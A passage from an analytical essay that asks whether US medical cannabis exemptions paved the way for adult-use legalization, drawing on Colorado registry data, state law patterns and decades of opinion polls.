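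The Marijuana Policy Project, founded in 1995, pursued medical and adult-use legalization at the same time. Its own history lists both kinds of campaign as parts of "dismantling cannabis prohibition". It gave legal advice on drafting Proposition 215. In 2002 its Nevada initiative to end penalties for adult possession failed with 39% of the vote. In 2004 it ran a medical initiative in Montana, which passed with 62%, and provided most of the money for an adult-use initiative in Alaska, which failed with 44%. It also backed Colorado's successful measure in 2012. This record supports one of Kilmer and MacCoun's implications, that the people who ran medical initiatives would go on to run adult-use ones. But the organization was already attempting adult-use legalization in 2002, so it might well have kept trying without any medical victories, although those victories presumably helped it raise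 money.

### Patients, doctors and freedom of treatment

Grossman's history gives reason to doubt that the whole movement was a front for legalizers. He places medical cannabis in a long American tradition of demanding the freedom to choose one's own treatment, and finds a close precedent in medical alcohol. National Prohibition allowed doctors to prescribe liquor. In 1921 Congress banned prescriptions for beer and tightened the limits on wine and spirits, and more than 100 prominent New York physicians organized to challenge those limits. They lost in the Supreme Court in 1926. Radical prohibitionists saw the campaign for medical alcohol as a way to undermine Prohibition itself. Yet some of the physicians' group's founders were fervent prohibitionists who insisted that it keep away from the repeal movement.

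Proposition 215 drew similar supporters in 1996. Richard Brookhiser, a journalist who had smoked cannabis as a cancer patient, supported it even though he was a conservative who backed the Christian Coalition. Anna Boyce, a nurse who signed the official argument for the measure, had seen cannabis help her late husband, a former Elks Club member, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initiative on Medical Use of Marijuana Pits Unlikely Foes* (1996).

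Patients later built organizations with interests of their own. Steph Sherer, who used cannabis for pain after a neck injury, founded Americans for Safe Access in 2002 and modeled it partly on the AIDS movement. The group takes no position on legalizing adult use, but other medical users, growers and sellers have openly opposed it. Some of them formed "Stoners Against Proposition 19" to fight California's 2010 adult-use initiative, which lost by seven percentage points. Many medical advocates also opposed Washington's successful 2012 initiative because it banned home growing and could expose patients to charges of impaired driving. Sellers also had a commercial reason to worry, and legalization in Washington led to the closure of hundreds of medical dispensaries.

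If a medical exemption protects a ban, some of the people who benefit from the exemption should oppose full legalization. Some legalizers feared that the exemption would protect the ban. Russ Belville, a cannabis blogger, called medical cannabis a "box canyon" and argued that reformers who fight only for medical use will get only medical use, under ever stricter rules. Proponents blamed the 2010 defeat on opponents within the medical cannabis community, but Grossman gives no figures showing that these opponents decided the outcome. Similar opposition failed in Washington in 2012 and in California in 2016, so if medical interests slowed repeal, they did not slow it for long.

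### How the opponents' warnings turned out

Fifty-seven of California's 58 district attorneys urged a "No" vote on Proposition 215, according to McCartney's *The DIS-implementation of Prop 215*. The Los Angeles Times' *Officials Denounce Marijuana Initiative* reported that the federal drug czar, Barry McCaffrey, called the measure a "cruel hoax". The official voter pamphlet, the California Attorney General's *Medical Use of Marijuana. Initiative Statute*, used the same phrase to head the argument against it. The table compares the pamphlet's main warnings with the text of the measure and with later events as Grossman describes them.

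| Warning in 1996 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| People could use cannabis for almost any complaint, such as stress or a stiff neck | Right. The catch-all clause allowed it, and Peron's reopened club served anyone with a doctor's recommendation, however mild the illness |
| Users would need no written prescription | Right. A doctor's spoken recommendation was enough |
| Children could use cannabis legally | Partly right. The measure set no minimum age, and Peron sold to older minors who had a recommendation |
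| People could grow unlimited amounts anywhere | Mostly wrong. The measure covered only a patient's personal medical use, but it did not say how many plants that meant |
| Dealers would find loopholes | Partly right. Shops claimed to be their customers' "primary caregivers". The courts closed Peron's club, but many others later opened in Los Angeles |
| The measure amounted to legalization | Wrong as a description of the law. Recreational use stayed illegal for another 20 years |

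The pamphlet also warned that the measure would teach young people that cannabis was safe, but campaign records cannot show whether it did. The warning about prescriptions was more a fair reading of the text than a prediction, and the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 215* (1996) confirmed it before the vote.

Supporters described the law's text accurately but were wrong about how people would use it. In their pamphlet reply to the opponents, Hallinan, Vasconcellos and Canter said that police could still arrest anyone for cannabis and that patients would gain only a defense in court. Police in hostile counties did keep arresting patients. But Zimmerman argued during the campaign that the law would make clubs like Peron's unnecessary, and just after the election his organization said the law applied to "relatively few people". Instead, the clubs multiplied. In *Proposition 215*,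 the law professor Michael Vitiello calls the result de facto legalization and parts of the campaign misleading.

Opponents foresaw better than supporters that the exemption would widen, but they were less interested in offering a narrower law to prevent it. At an October 1997 hearing, printed as the House Judiciary Committee's *Medical Marijuana Referenda Movement in America* (1999), subcommittee chairman Bill McCollum called the state initiatives "drug legalization masquerading as compassion for the dying". Representative Barney Frank replied that if the initiatives were too broad, Congress could write a federal law that gave effect to them only as far as medicine justified, but Congress passed no such law.

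### Why motives cannot settle the question

An advocate's plan to use medical exemptions as a step toward full legalization is weak evidence that they worked that way. Stroup announced such a plan in 1979, but the medical laws of that period collapsed. Peron opposed adult-use legalization, yet the exemption he helped write may have done more to bring it about than anything Stroup planned. Exempting patients could make voters more relaxed about cannabis whether or not anyone intended it, because voters could react only to what they saw, such as a nurse on television or a shop in the neighborhood. A sincere nurse may well have persuaded more of them than a strategist could.

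Evidence that advocates acted strategically makes it harder to tell whether medical exemptions helped bring about full legalization. Nadelmann backed medical cannabis because polls showed that the public already favored it, and a sensible strategist would choose states the same way. Exemptions would then come first in states that were likely to legalize early anyway, so the same sequence of laws could appear whether or not the wedge campaign had any effect.

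## Statutes and patient records: how the exemptions widened

Medical cannabis exemptions widened, as opponents of Proposition 215 had predicted, but legislators did less of the widening than one might expect. The number of registered patients in Colorado grew 25-fold between January 2009 and June 2011, while the state's qualifying conditions (the illnesses and symptoms that entitle a person to use the exemption) did not change. Most of that growth came from doctors, patients and shopkeepers making fuller use of the law's existing wording.

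### Wording that let more people in

The broadest wording came first. California's *Compassionate Use Act of 1996*, which voters approved as Proposition 215, declares that "seriously ill Californians" have a right to use cannabis when a physician recommends it. It lists eight conditions, including cancer, AIDS, arthritis and migraine, and then adds "any other illness for which marijuana provides relief".

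This catch-all clause makes relief the test of eligibility, so patients who feel better after using the drug have more or less shown that they qualify. The reference to serious illness did little to narrow the clause. A law this open can cover more people every year without being amended. *Long term marijuana users seeking medical cannabis in California (2001–2007)* (O'Connell and Bou-Matar, 2007) cites an estimate that 250,000 to 350,000 Californians had a doctor's recommendation by 2007.

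Other states wrote weaker or stronger versions of the clause. *Comparing medical cannabis use in 5 US states* (Mahabir, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules in force in August 2020. Massachusetts listed about nine diseases and let a doctor add any other condition in writing. Maryland accepted other severe chronic conditions, but only if other treatments had failed. Maine had no list of diseases and required only that the medical provider think cannabis was likely to help with a debilitating condition.

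A listed symptom can work much like a catch-all if nobody can check it. A doctor can measure the eye pressure that goes with glaucoma and test blood for HIV, but has to rely largely on the patient's own report for severe pain. A state that lists severe pain in practice leaves much of the decision to the patient and whichever doctor the patient chooses.

States could also add conditions later, and Colorado's experience suggests that the outcome depended on who decided. By early 2009 the state's health officials had received four petitions, to add Parkinson's disease, asthma, anxiety and bipolar disorder, and had denied them all for lack of scientific evidence. Legislators were more generous, and by 2020 they had added post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), autism and, in effect a catch-all clause, any condition for which a doctor could prescribe an opioid.

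### Colorado's registry

Amendment 20, which Colorado voters passed in 2000, was stricter than California's law. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Medical Marijuana Regulatory System, Part II* (2013) describes its rules. A patient needed a diagnosis of cancer, glaucoma or HIV/AIDS, or of a chronic condition that caused wasting, severe pain, severe nausea, seizures or persistent muscle spasms. A doctor with a "bona fide" relationship to the patient had to certify the diagnosis, and the state then issued a "red card". Patients could have up to six plants and two ounces of cannabis unless the doctor recommended more. The auditors also found nothing to suggest that medical cannabis was substantively different from recreational cannabis.

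For eight years few people signed up. The Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment's *Medical Marijuana Registry Program Update* (2009) counted 5,051 valid cards at the end of January 2009. The table adds counts from the department's updates of June, September and November 2009 and June 2011, followed by later counts from the auditors and the local press.

| Date | Patients with valid cards | Share reporting severe pain |
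|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 5,051 | 87% |
| June 2009 | 8,918 | 89% |
| September 2009 | 17,356 | 90% |
| November 2009 | 30,919 | 92% |
| June 2011 | 128,698 | 94% |
| November 2011 | 80,558 | not given |
| March 2013 | about 108,000 | 94% |
| January 2014 | 110,979 | not given |

The usual explanation for the surge is a federal memo of October 19, 2009. In his *Memorandum for Selected United States Attorneys*, Deputy Attorney General David Ogden advised federal prosecutors not to spend resources on people in "clear and unambiguous compliance" with state medical cannabis laws. He gave cancer patients and their caregivers as examples. Colorado's health department named the memo as one reason for the rise in applications, and the Washington Examiner's *Medical marijuana industry still growing in Colorado* dates the industry's takeoff to it.

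The registry figures only partly fit this explanation, because the boom began before Ogden wrote his memo. The number of cards more than tripled between January and September, and monthly growth rose from about 12% in the first half of the year to about 25% over the summer. It was about 33% in the two months that included the memo. If the summer rate had continued, Colorado would have had about 27,000 cards at the end of November instead of 30,919. The memo may have had more effect in 2010, once would-be shop owners and cautious doctors had absorbed it, and some people may have anticipated a softer policy as soon as Barack Obama took office.

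A decision within Colorado explains the early growth at least as well. Amendment 20 let a patient get cannabis from a "primary caregiver", someone with significant responsibility for the patient's well-being. *Growing Pains*, a 2010 news story from the Media Awareness Project, reports that before the Ogden memo the state Board of Health chose not to limit how many patients one caregiver could have. Without a limit, a shop could act as caregiver to hundreds of customers. Amendment 20 made no provision for shops, yet state officials at one point estimated that 1,100 were open. Ogden had not approved of them either, writing that prosecuting businesses that unlawfully sold cannabis for profit remained a priority.

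State officials doubted that all the new patients were ill. In The Gazette's *Finger pushing* (2009), Colorado's chief medical officer, Ned Calonge, called it "concerning" that so many applications came from young men with severe pain, since chronic debilitating illness is uncommon at their age. Brian Vicente, a medical cannabis advocate, replied that pain affects people of all ages and that the state should not second-guess doctors. The average age on the registry rose only from 39 in January 2009 to 40 in June 2011, so older patients must have been joining quickly too.

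The number of registered patients with the gravest illnesses grew even as their share of the registry shrank. Between January 2009 and June 2011, patients reporting cancer fell from 4% to 2% of the total, but their number rose about fifteenfold, from 190 to 2,805. The number with HIV or AIDS rose from 93 to 678, and the number reporting severe pain rose from 4,388 to 121,397. The falling percentages are therefore not evidence that healthy people crowded out the sick.

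### Twelve doctors and half the patients

The strongest evidence of abuse in Colorado concerns the doctors. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor reported that, as of October 2012, 903 physicians had recommended cannabis for the state's current cardholders, but 12 of them accounted for half the patients. Those 12 averaged about 4,500 patients each, and the others about 60. One doctor had more than 8,400. A typical family doctor has 2,300 patients in all, according to a study cited in The Durango Herald's report on the audit.

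An innocent explanation for some of this is that many doctors did not want to recommend a drug that federal law prohibited, as the health department reported in 2009. If most doctors refuse, patients will go to the few who agree. But it is hard to see how a doctor with thousands of patients could have had the genuine relationship with each that the law required. The auditors also found a recommendation for 501 plants and another for 75 ounces, when the standard limits were six plants and two ounces.

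The state did little checking. By November 2009 the registry had received 33,614 applications and recorded 27 denials. Officials verified that a doctor had signed the form, and the doctor was supposed to verify the illness. A few permissive doctors could therefore widen the exemption for anyone willing to travel to them, even if the other 890 were careful.

### Licensing what the first law had not foreseen

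In 2010 Colorado's legislature licensed the shops when it could have closed them. House Bill 10-1284 created state licenses for businesses that grew and sold medical cannabis, froze applications for new businesses, and let towns and counties ban them. It also limited most caregivers to five patients. A companion law, Senate Bill 10-109, defined the relationship a doctor needed with a patient before recommending cannabis, and barred doctors with a financial interest in a cannabis business from recommending it.

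These laws tightened supervision of the trade but also made it much more secure. Shops that had relied on a broad reading of the word "caregiver" now had a statutory basis. The state gained inspectors, license fees and a Medical Marijuana Enforcement Division.

Patient numbers then fell by more than 48,000 between June and November 2011. Westword, a Denver weekly, reported that activists pointed to the new regulation of shops, while health officials thought some patients were delaying renewal until the card fee dropped from $90 to $35. The second explanation looks more likely, since the registry was back to about 108,500 patients by the end of 2012 with the regulations still in place. The number of cardholders depends on how many people qualify and on whether they think a card is worth the price and paperwork.

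After Colorado voted for adult-use legalization in November 2012, the state reused much of its medical cannabis system. It put the existing enforcement division in charge of both industries and dropped "Medical" from the division's name. Existing medical businesses could apply for adult-use licenses from October 2013, nine months before anyone else. This is good evidence for part of Volokh's point about costs, that a first step can pay for things a second step needs. It is weaker evidence about why people voted as they did, because the state reused the system only after the vote.

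### Federal tolerance, with conditions

Federal policy after 2009 encouraged states to keep their medical programs and control them more closely. Hannah and Mallinson (2020) argue in *How the US states have learned from each other* that the earliest laws were vague because states feared that federal prosecutors would pursue officials who administered anything more elaborate. These laws mostly gave patients a defense in court, with little state oversight. Once the Ogden memo advised federal prosecutors to leave alone people who clearly complied with state law, states had a reason to write rules detailed enough for people to follow.

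His successor, James Cole, issued two more memos. The first, in 2011, took a harder line on states that planned to license large-scale growing. Several federal prosecutors had sent such states discouraging letters, and Cole called the letters "entirely consistent" with Ogden's guidance. The second, in 2013, was more lenient. Colorado and Washington had by then legalized adult use, and the memo indicated that federal prosecutors would generally leave a state alone if it regulated cannabis strictly. Cole later summarized the message to states as "You guys have to become serious about your regulatory enforcement here." The Justice Department withdrew this guidance in 2018.

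Congress's protection has lasted longer. The spending rider that stops the Justice Department from interfering with medical programs lets the states it names carry out "their own laws" on medical cannabis, according to Cannabis Business Times' *GOP Lawmakers Once Again Trying to Strip White House Rescheduling Powers*. Congress did not say which illnesses count, so a state that admits nearly everyone gets the same protection as one that admits only the gravely ill. But the list of states can lag behind state law. The Marijuana Herald's *U.S. Congress Drops Attempt to Block Marijuana Rescheduling in New Federal Spending* (2026) reports that Congress again left out Nebraska, with no clear explanation. Angell (2026) reports in *Senate Panel Proposes Extending State Medical Marijuana Protections, Without House's Anti-Rescheduling Provision* that the Senate's spending committee has proposed keeping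 the rider for another year.

Because the rider does not cover adult use, it has given states and sellers a reason to widen the medical exemption instead of repealing the ban. A shop that requires a doctor's note but serves nearly every adult has more federal protection than one that serves every adult without a note. Federal tolerance, which Kilmer and MacCoun list among the channels toward legalization, may therefore also have helped to keep some markets medical.

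According to the political scientists Hannah and Mallinson, later states generally controlled supply more tightly than California did in 1996, so exemptions did not simply get looser. These states required testing, licensed the whole chain from farm to shop, and often restricted or banned growing at home. Some of these rules protected patients, and some, Hannah and Mallinson point out, appeased commercial producers who did not want customers growing their own. Campaigners also shifted their focus from patients with AIDS and cancer toward children with severe epilepsy and veterans with PTSD, partly because conservative legislators found these children and veterans more sympathetic.

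### Oklahoma and Connecticut

Oklahoma became the 30th state with a medical exemption on June 26, 2018, when voters approved State Question 788 (Kramer, 2018). The measure went further than California's law because it listed no qualifying conditions and required only a doctor's signature. Oklahoma later licensed a far larger share of its residents than Colorado, where cards peaked at 128,698, about one for every forty residents.

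Oklahoma's rules on who could be a patient were as broad as a medical exemption could be from the start, so there was very little left to widen. Yet the state's voters rejected adult-use legalization in 2023. Evidently, a very wide exemption can exist without leading soon to the repeal of prohibition.

Connecticut began as one of the stricter states. Its 2012 law named eleven conditions and let state officials add others after a board of physicians had considered them. By August 2020 the list, which Mahabir and colleagues reproduce, had grown to 36 entries, but patients still had to have a particular disease to qualify. Most entries were narrow, such as "neuropathic facial pain" or severe rheumatoid arthritis, and chronic pain in general was still not among them.

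Mahabir and colleagues work for CB2 Insights, which runs clinics that certify people as medical cannabis patients. They compared 53,963 adults who visited the company's clinics in five states between November 2018 and March 2020. Patients had to bring medical records or a letter from another doctor. The reasons patients gave for wanting cannabis followed each state's law quite closely.

| State | Rule on conditions in August 2020 | Main reason patients gave |
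|---|---|---|
| Colorado | List including severe pain, PTSD and anything treatable with opioids | Chronic pain (78.7%) |
| Connecticut | 36 specific entries, including PTSD but not chronic pain in general | PTSD (70.4%) |
| Maine | Provider's opinion | Chronic pain, anxiety, or back and neck problems |
| Maryland | List including chronic pain, plus severe conditions that other treatments had not helped | The same three, in a different order |
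| Massachusetts | List, plus anything a doctor determined in writing | The same three, in a different order |

Trauma is very unlikely to be so much more common in Connecticut than in Massachusetts next door. People with back pain in Connecticut may have stayed away because they could not qualify, leaving a group in which PTSD was common. People with several complaints may also have put forward the one on the list. About 35% of the Connecticut patients reported five or more conditions besides the main one, so many had a choice. Some may have exaggerated. The Connecticut figures come from a single clinic in Hartford, which could have had an unusual clientele, but a strict list probably changes both who becomes a patient and what patients tell the doctor.

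### State laws from 1990 to 2012

Any one state may be unusual. In *Understanding Patterns in Medical Marijuana Laws*, a RAND Corporation working paper, Hunt, Miles and Boustead (2013) looked for patterns in the laws of all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1990 to 2012. For each jurisdiction in each year (1,173 state-years in total), they recorded the answers to 31 yes-or-no questions, such as whether patients could grow cannabis at home, whether shops were legal and whether the law mentioned glaucoma.

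Hunt and her colleagues then used latent class analysis and settled on five groups. This statistical method sorts cases into groups according to which answers tend to occur together. The researcher chooses the number of groups and names them, but does not define them beforehand.

| Class | What a typical law allowed | Share of all state-years | Share in 1990 | Share in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
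| Unacceptable | Nothing | 53% | 65% | 39% |
| Research Purposes | Cannabis for therapeutic research only | 23% | 24% | 18% |
| Pharmaceutical Framework | Often a doctor's prescription, but with no legal way to fill it | 12% | 12% | 10% |
| Home Remedy | Home growing for a short list of illnesses | 3% | 0% | 4% |
| Mixed Supply | Usually home growing, sometimes shops or state supply | 10% | 0% | 29% |

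The second and third classes are probably mostly what remained of the laws that states passed around 1980. Few of those laws ever got cannabis to a patient. Only the last two classes include working exemptions, and by 2012 nearly all the states with a working exemption were in Mixed Supply.

Hunt and colleagues estimated how a state's class in one year affected its chance of being in each class the next. A state with a Home Remedy law was 13 percentage points more likely to have a Mixed Supply law the following year than a state in the Unacceptable class. They conclude that broader supply tended to follow a limited home-growing law that voters had passed by initiative. If they are right, the statutory exemptions widened in stages.

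This finding is uncertain. There were only about 30 Home Remedy state-years, so an extra 13 percentage points amounts to roughly four states changing class, and the margin of error runs from almost zero to about 26 points. The distinction between the two classes also depends on how the analysis is done. When the researchers dropped one of their questions as a check, and again when they dated laws from enactment instead of from when they took effect, the method still produced five groups, but Home Remedy and Mixed Supply merged into one, leaving no step between them to measure.

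The move to Mixed Supply also tightened the rules on registration while loosening those on pain. No Home Remedy law made patients register, but patients had to register in 45% of Mixed Supply state-years. Every Home Remedy law covered pain only if a disease or its treatment caused it, while in 28% of Mixed Supply state-years the law covered pain whatever its cause.

Catch-all clauses like California's were rare, appearing in 14% of the Mixed Supply state-years, or about 16. California's law had been in force for 16 of the years in the study, so it may account for nearly all of them. Most states that adopted exemptions in this period evidently looked at California's wording and chose something narrower. The classification ends in 2012, before Oklahoma's law and most of the additions in Connecticut and Colorado. It also records only what the laws allowed, so it shows hardly any change in Colorado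 during 2009, when the state's patient numbers grew sixfold.

### Who applied, and what their past use shows

California kept no compulsory register of patients, so the best early data on them come from the records of Thomas O'Connell, a doctor in private practice in Oakland. Between late 2001 and mid-2007, he interviewed 4,117 people who came to him for a recommendation. O'Connell and Bou-Matar report that 77% were men and the median age was 32. Of the 3,038 people he asked, 88% had first tried cannabis before they were 19. Nearly 90% of those asked about current use said they used it daily or almost daily.

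Opponents of medical exemptions could easily read this as proof that the patients were recreational users with a doctor's note, but O'Connell and Bou-Matar think most of the applicants had been treating themselves since adolescence, chiefly for anxiety and other emotional symptoms, and discovered only later that cannabis also helped with physical ones. As evidence, they point out that 87% of the applicants who were asked about alcohol were drinking less than half as much as at their lifetime peak. But people often drink less as they get older, and the study had no comparison group. The applicants had also all chosen this doctor and wanted his approval.

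Past recreational use is poor evidence that a medical need is false. Someone who smoked cannabis at 17 can develop arthritis at 50. People who have used cannabis also know how it affects them and are less afraid of it, so they are more likely to ask for it when they fall ill. Suppose 1,000 people have severe pain that cannabis would ease, and half of them have used it before. If 30% of the experienced group and 15% of the others apply for a card, 150 applicants will have used cannabis before and 75 will not. Two thirds of the applicants will then be past users, even though all of them have a real medical need.

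At CB2 Insights' clinics, 67% of patients had previous experience with cannabis, about the same two thirds as in the invented example. Either genuine patients or healthy people looking for a legal supply could produce that figure, so we cannot use it to tell the two groups apart. Medical records would be better evidence, as would records of whether people used less when their symptoms improved.

Even with perfect records, some cases would be hard to classify. One of O'Connell's applicants, a construction cost estimator, said that two puffs and a morning coffee made him the best estimator in the firm. O'Connell and Bou-Matar treat such use as relief of work-related anxiety, and they conclude that medical use should be open to all long-term users who have found cannabis beneficial. That comes close to Dennis Peron's view that all adult use is medical. A doctor who shares this view can sign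 nearly every application in good faith, so an exemption that relies on doctors' judgment can widen a long way without anybody lying.

### Patients after adult-use legalization

Most Colorado patients at first kept their medical cards after the state let any adult possess cannabis. If they had registered only to get around the ban, most should have let their cards lapse. Westword reported that the registry had 109,292 patients in July 2013, nine months after the adult-use vote, and was still growing. It reached 110,979 on January 1, 2014, according to the paper's publisher, Voice Media Group. Up to 37,000 people left the registry during 2013, but slightly more joined.

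These counts come too early to settle the question, because adult-use shops opened only on that same New Year's Day, and until then people needed a card to buy cannabis in a legal shop. The state auditors had also foreseen other reasons to keep a card, since medical cannabis would carry lower taxes and people under 21 could not use the adult market. The CB2 Insights clinics certified, or at least assessed, more than 16,000 people in Colorado and nearly 28,000 in Massachusetts between late 2018 and early 2020, after both states had legalized adult use. Those people paid for an appointment to get a medical status that most of them no longer needed for legal possession.

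A survey in California is less affected by financial motives than card counts are. After voters passed Proposition 64 in 2016, adults there no longer needed a doctor's recommendation. *Medicinal and combined medicinal/recreational cannabis use in California* (Ageze, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 4,020 current users in the winter of 2022–23, weighted to match the state's population of users. In the survey, 18% said they used cannabis only as medicine, 39% only for recreation and 43% for both. So 61% described at least some of their use as medical, even though they had nothing to gain by doing so.

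People who used cannabis only as medicine had started at an average age of 34, compared with 23 for those who also used it recreationally. O'Connell's applicants, nearly all of whom had started in their teens, look more like the second group. Exemptions and bans both depend on officials being able to classify each user as medical or recreational, but the largest group in California used cannabis for both purposes. In that group, 75% wanted to feel high as well as relieve their symptoms, as did 42% of those who described their use as purely medicinal.

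## Opinion data: did medical exemptions change minds?

In 1995, the year before California exempted patients from its ban, 25% of Americans thought marijuana use should be legal. By 2016, 60% did. Kilmer and MacCoun listed a change in public attitudes among their five channels from medical cannabis to legalization, and their theory predicts a rise like this. But support for same-sex marriage, which had no medical exemption, rose about as much over the same two decades.

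### Half a century of polls

Gallup has asked about legalization in almost the same words since 1969, and *10 facts about Americans and marijuana* (Cerda and Gramlich, 2026) reprints the whole series. The table divides the series into periods and adds what the states were doing about medical use in each.

| Period | Share who said "legal" | Average change per year | State medical laws |
|---|---|---|---|
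| 1969–1977 | 12% to 28% | +2.0 points | None |
| 1977–1985 | 28% to 23% | −0.6 | About 30 states passed them, but few supplied any patients |
| 1985–1995 | 23% to 25% | +0.2 | States repealed some of these laws or let them expire |
| 1995–2005 | 25% to 36% | +1.1 | First lasting exemptions, starting with California |
| 2005–2016 | 36% to 60% | +2.2 | Exemptions spread, and eight states legalized adult use |
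| 2016–2023 | 60% to 70% | +1.4 | Exemptions and adult-use laws both spread |
| 2023–2025 | 70% to 64% | −3.0 | Exemptions stayed in place |

Opinion data from after 1996 fit the wedge claim fairly well, but the earlier data do not. Between 1969 and 1977, before any state had passed a medical law, support rose almost as fast as it did between 2005 and 2016. It then slipped while states were passing medical laws. Those laws had few effects that voters could see, but they did put legislatures on record that the drug might be a medicine. If people treat the law as evidence, as Volokh thinks, the laws should have had some effect on opinion.

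Gallup's series has no reading between 1985 and 1995, so it cannot show when the later rise began. Schwadel and Ellison (2017), in *Period and Cohort Changes in Americans’ Support for Marijuana Legalization*, date the start of the sharp increase to roughly 1990. If they are right, support was already rising several years before Proposition 215.

Support for legalization in the newest polls ranges from 55% to 64%, with wide gaps between the parties. The table combines Gallup's October 2025 results from *Americans Much More Positive About Progress on Drugs*; a Pew Research Center survey of 8,512 adults that Cerda and Gramlich report; and an April 2026 YouGov poll, with party figures from Marijuana Moment. Gallup's Republican figure comes from Cannabis Business Times' *GOP Support for Cannabis Legalization Dwindles to 40% Under Trump*.

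| Poll | Position | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, October 2025 | Use should be legal | 64% | 85% | 66% | 40% |
| Pew, January 2026 | Legal for both medical and recreational use | 55% | 67% | Counted with the party they lean toward | 44% |
| YouGov, April 2026 | Support making use legal | 59% | 75% | 54% | 50% |

Republicans account for the recent fall in support for legalization in Gallup's polls. Their support reached 55% in 2023 and then dropped 13 points in the year to October 2025. Gallup interviewed only 1,000 people, so the size of that drop is uncertain, and YouGov found Republicans evenly split a few months later. But Morning Consult (2025) also found support falling, from 74% to 62% among millennials over a few years. No state withdrew its medical exemption in this period, so something other than the exemptions can evidently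 shift opinion on cannabis a lot in a short time, and it may also have done so while support was rising.

The polls show different levels of support partly because their questions differ. Pew let people choose "medical use only", and 33% did, while 11% wanted the drug illegal for everyone. Gallup offers only legal or not legal, so people who want cannabis legal only for patients have no accurate answer. Gallup's figure for support is nine points higher than Pew's. If the medical-only group accounted for that whole gap, about a quarter of them would be answering "legal" to Gallup. Some of the rise in Gallup's series may therefore come from people who came to accept medical use only.

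Polls that ask only about medical use find close to unanimous support. Hudak and Stenglein (2020) report in *Public Opinion and America's Experimentation with Cannabis Reform* that from 2014 onward, 84% to 88% of people told CBS News that doctors should be allowed to prescribe small amounts for serious illnesses. In Quinnipiac's 2017 and 2018 polls, 91% to 94% favored legal access with a doctor's prescription. Support for medical use thus had almost no room to grow by 2014, yet support for general legalization in Gallup's polls rose from 51% in 2014 to 66% in 2018. Either acceptance of medical use takes years to spread to recreational use, or something else was changing people's minds.

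Pew's medical-only group corresponds to the middle group in Volokh's example. That group and the prohibitionists now make up 44% of the country, too few to block legalization. They make up 55% of Republicans and 62% of conservative Republicans, which may be why most states that have stopped at a medical exemption are conservative.

### The comparison with same-sex marriage

Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* reports that 11.6% of Americans thought same-sex couples should have a legal right to marry in 1988, and 59.2% did in 2016, based on the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. The Patriot Post (2012) cites a 1996 Gallup poll that found 27% support. About a quarter of the public supported same-sex marriage in the mid-1990s and about three fifths did in 2016, and support for legal cannabis was similar in both periods.

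Support for same-sex marriage rose by more than 30 points in twenty years without anything like a medical exemption, so a rise that large does not require one. The obvious explanation is that a common cause made Americans more tolerant of both same-sex marriage and legal marijuana. *Should Mary and Jane Be Legal?* (Schnabel and Sevell, 2017) used the General Social Survey from 1988 to 2014 to compare people who supported both reforms, only one, or neither. According to Reason's *What Does Rising Support for Legalizing Both Marijuana and Same-Sex Marriage Mean?*, the results suggest that the public may have come to value individual autonomy more.

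The comparison is more telling if such rises are rare, because two in the same years would then look like more than a coincidence. Rosenfeld cites earlier research by Page and Shapiro, who found that average opinion on most questions stays fairly stable over time. But anyone looking for a match to the cannabis figures will naturally choose one of the few other issues on which support soared. A common cause, if there was one, must have been narrower than a general move to the left, which should have raised support for abortion rights too and did not. Dionne and Galston, in *The New Politics of Marijuana Legalization*, written soon after the 2012 votes in Colorado and Washington, pointed out that young adults were not significantly more pro-choice than their parents and grandparents. They also doubted that opinion on cannabis would follow the path of same-sex marriage exactly.

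The two rises could also have had separate causes. Many people came to accept same-sex couples after a friend or relative came out, and meeting patients may have done something similar for cannabis. Several states also offered same-sex couples civil unions before allowing them to marry. Civil unions, like medical exemptions, are a halfway step, and if halfway steps change minds, they could have raised support in both cases. The comparison is good evidence against the claim that cannabis needed a medical exemption to become popular, but it cannot show whether support would have reached 60% in 2016, or only 45%, if no state had exempted patients.

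### New generations or changed minds

Public opinion can shift because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Generational replacement is slow. If newcomers replaced a third of all adults between 1995 and 2016, and everyone who died had opposed legalization while every newcomer supported it, support would have risen by 33 points, less than the 35 that Gallup recorded. In the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Changing minds*, Schwadel also says that too few members of the older generations had died for replacement to explain so fast a change.

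Schwadel and Ellison tested this on 26,307 people aged 25 and over in the General Social Survey between 1973 and 2014. Their statistical model separates the effects of age, survey year and birth cohort, which always takes some assumptions because any two of these determine the third. They found that baby boomers were unusually favorable to legalization and that support was lower among older people, but most of the rise came from all generations becoming more favorable at about the same time.

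Felson, Adamczyk and Thomas (2019), in *How and Why Have Attitudes about Cannabis Legalization Changed so Much?*, also used the General Social Survey and likewise found that most Americans grew more liberal about cannabis, whatever their race, sex, education, party or religion.

These findings are consistent with the wedge claim. If generational replacement had driven the rise, the exemptions could have contributed little to it, because they came too late to shape most voters' upbringing. But the findings do not favor exemptions over other explanations, since any national event or trend could have changed minds in every generation at once.

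Felson and colleagues examined some rival explanations and ruled out growth in the number of users. In *Why Do So Many Americans Now Support Legalizing Marijuana?*, an article for The Conversation, they report that about 10% of adults had used cannabis in the previous year in 2002 and 13.5% in 2015, while Gallup's measure of support rose by 24 points between 2003 and 2015. Even if every additional user had become a supporter, most of the rise would remain unexplained. They think three other changes contributed: fewer Americans belonged to a religion, fewer wanted harsh punishment for crime, and the news media portrayed cannabis differently. The decline of religion could also help explain the rise in support for same-sex marriage. They are less sure about punishment, because people who came to favor legalization may have turned against harsh sentences as a result.

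### Opinion in states with and without exemptions

Few good studies have compared changes in opinion between states that exempted patients and states that did not. One reason is that ordinary polls are too small. A national sample of 1,000 people includes an average of 20 per state, far too few to detect a shift of a few points. Hudak and Stenglein add that state polls are often about a particular ballot measure, and a voter can support legalization but dislike the measure.

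The indirect evidence gives the wedge claim little support. Schwadel and Ellison found that regional differences in support for legalization shrank between 1973 and 2014. The Pacific states had long been among the most favorable, and all five had exempted patients by 2000. If exemptions changed minds mainly among people in states that had them, the Pacific states should have pulled further ahead of the rest of the country. But the Pacific states had fewer people left to persuade, and residents of other regions could read about California's patients in the news.

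Felson and colleagues found that legalization in one state did not change attitudes in neighboring states. This is evidence against the idea that seeing legalization in a neighboring state persuades people, but not against a nationwide effect.

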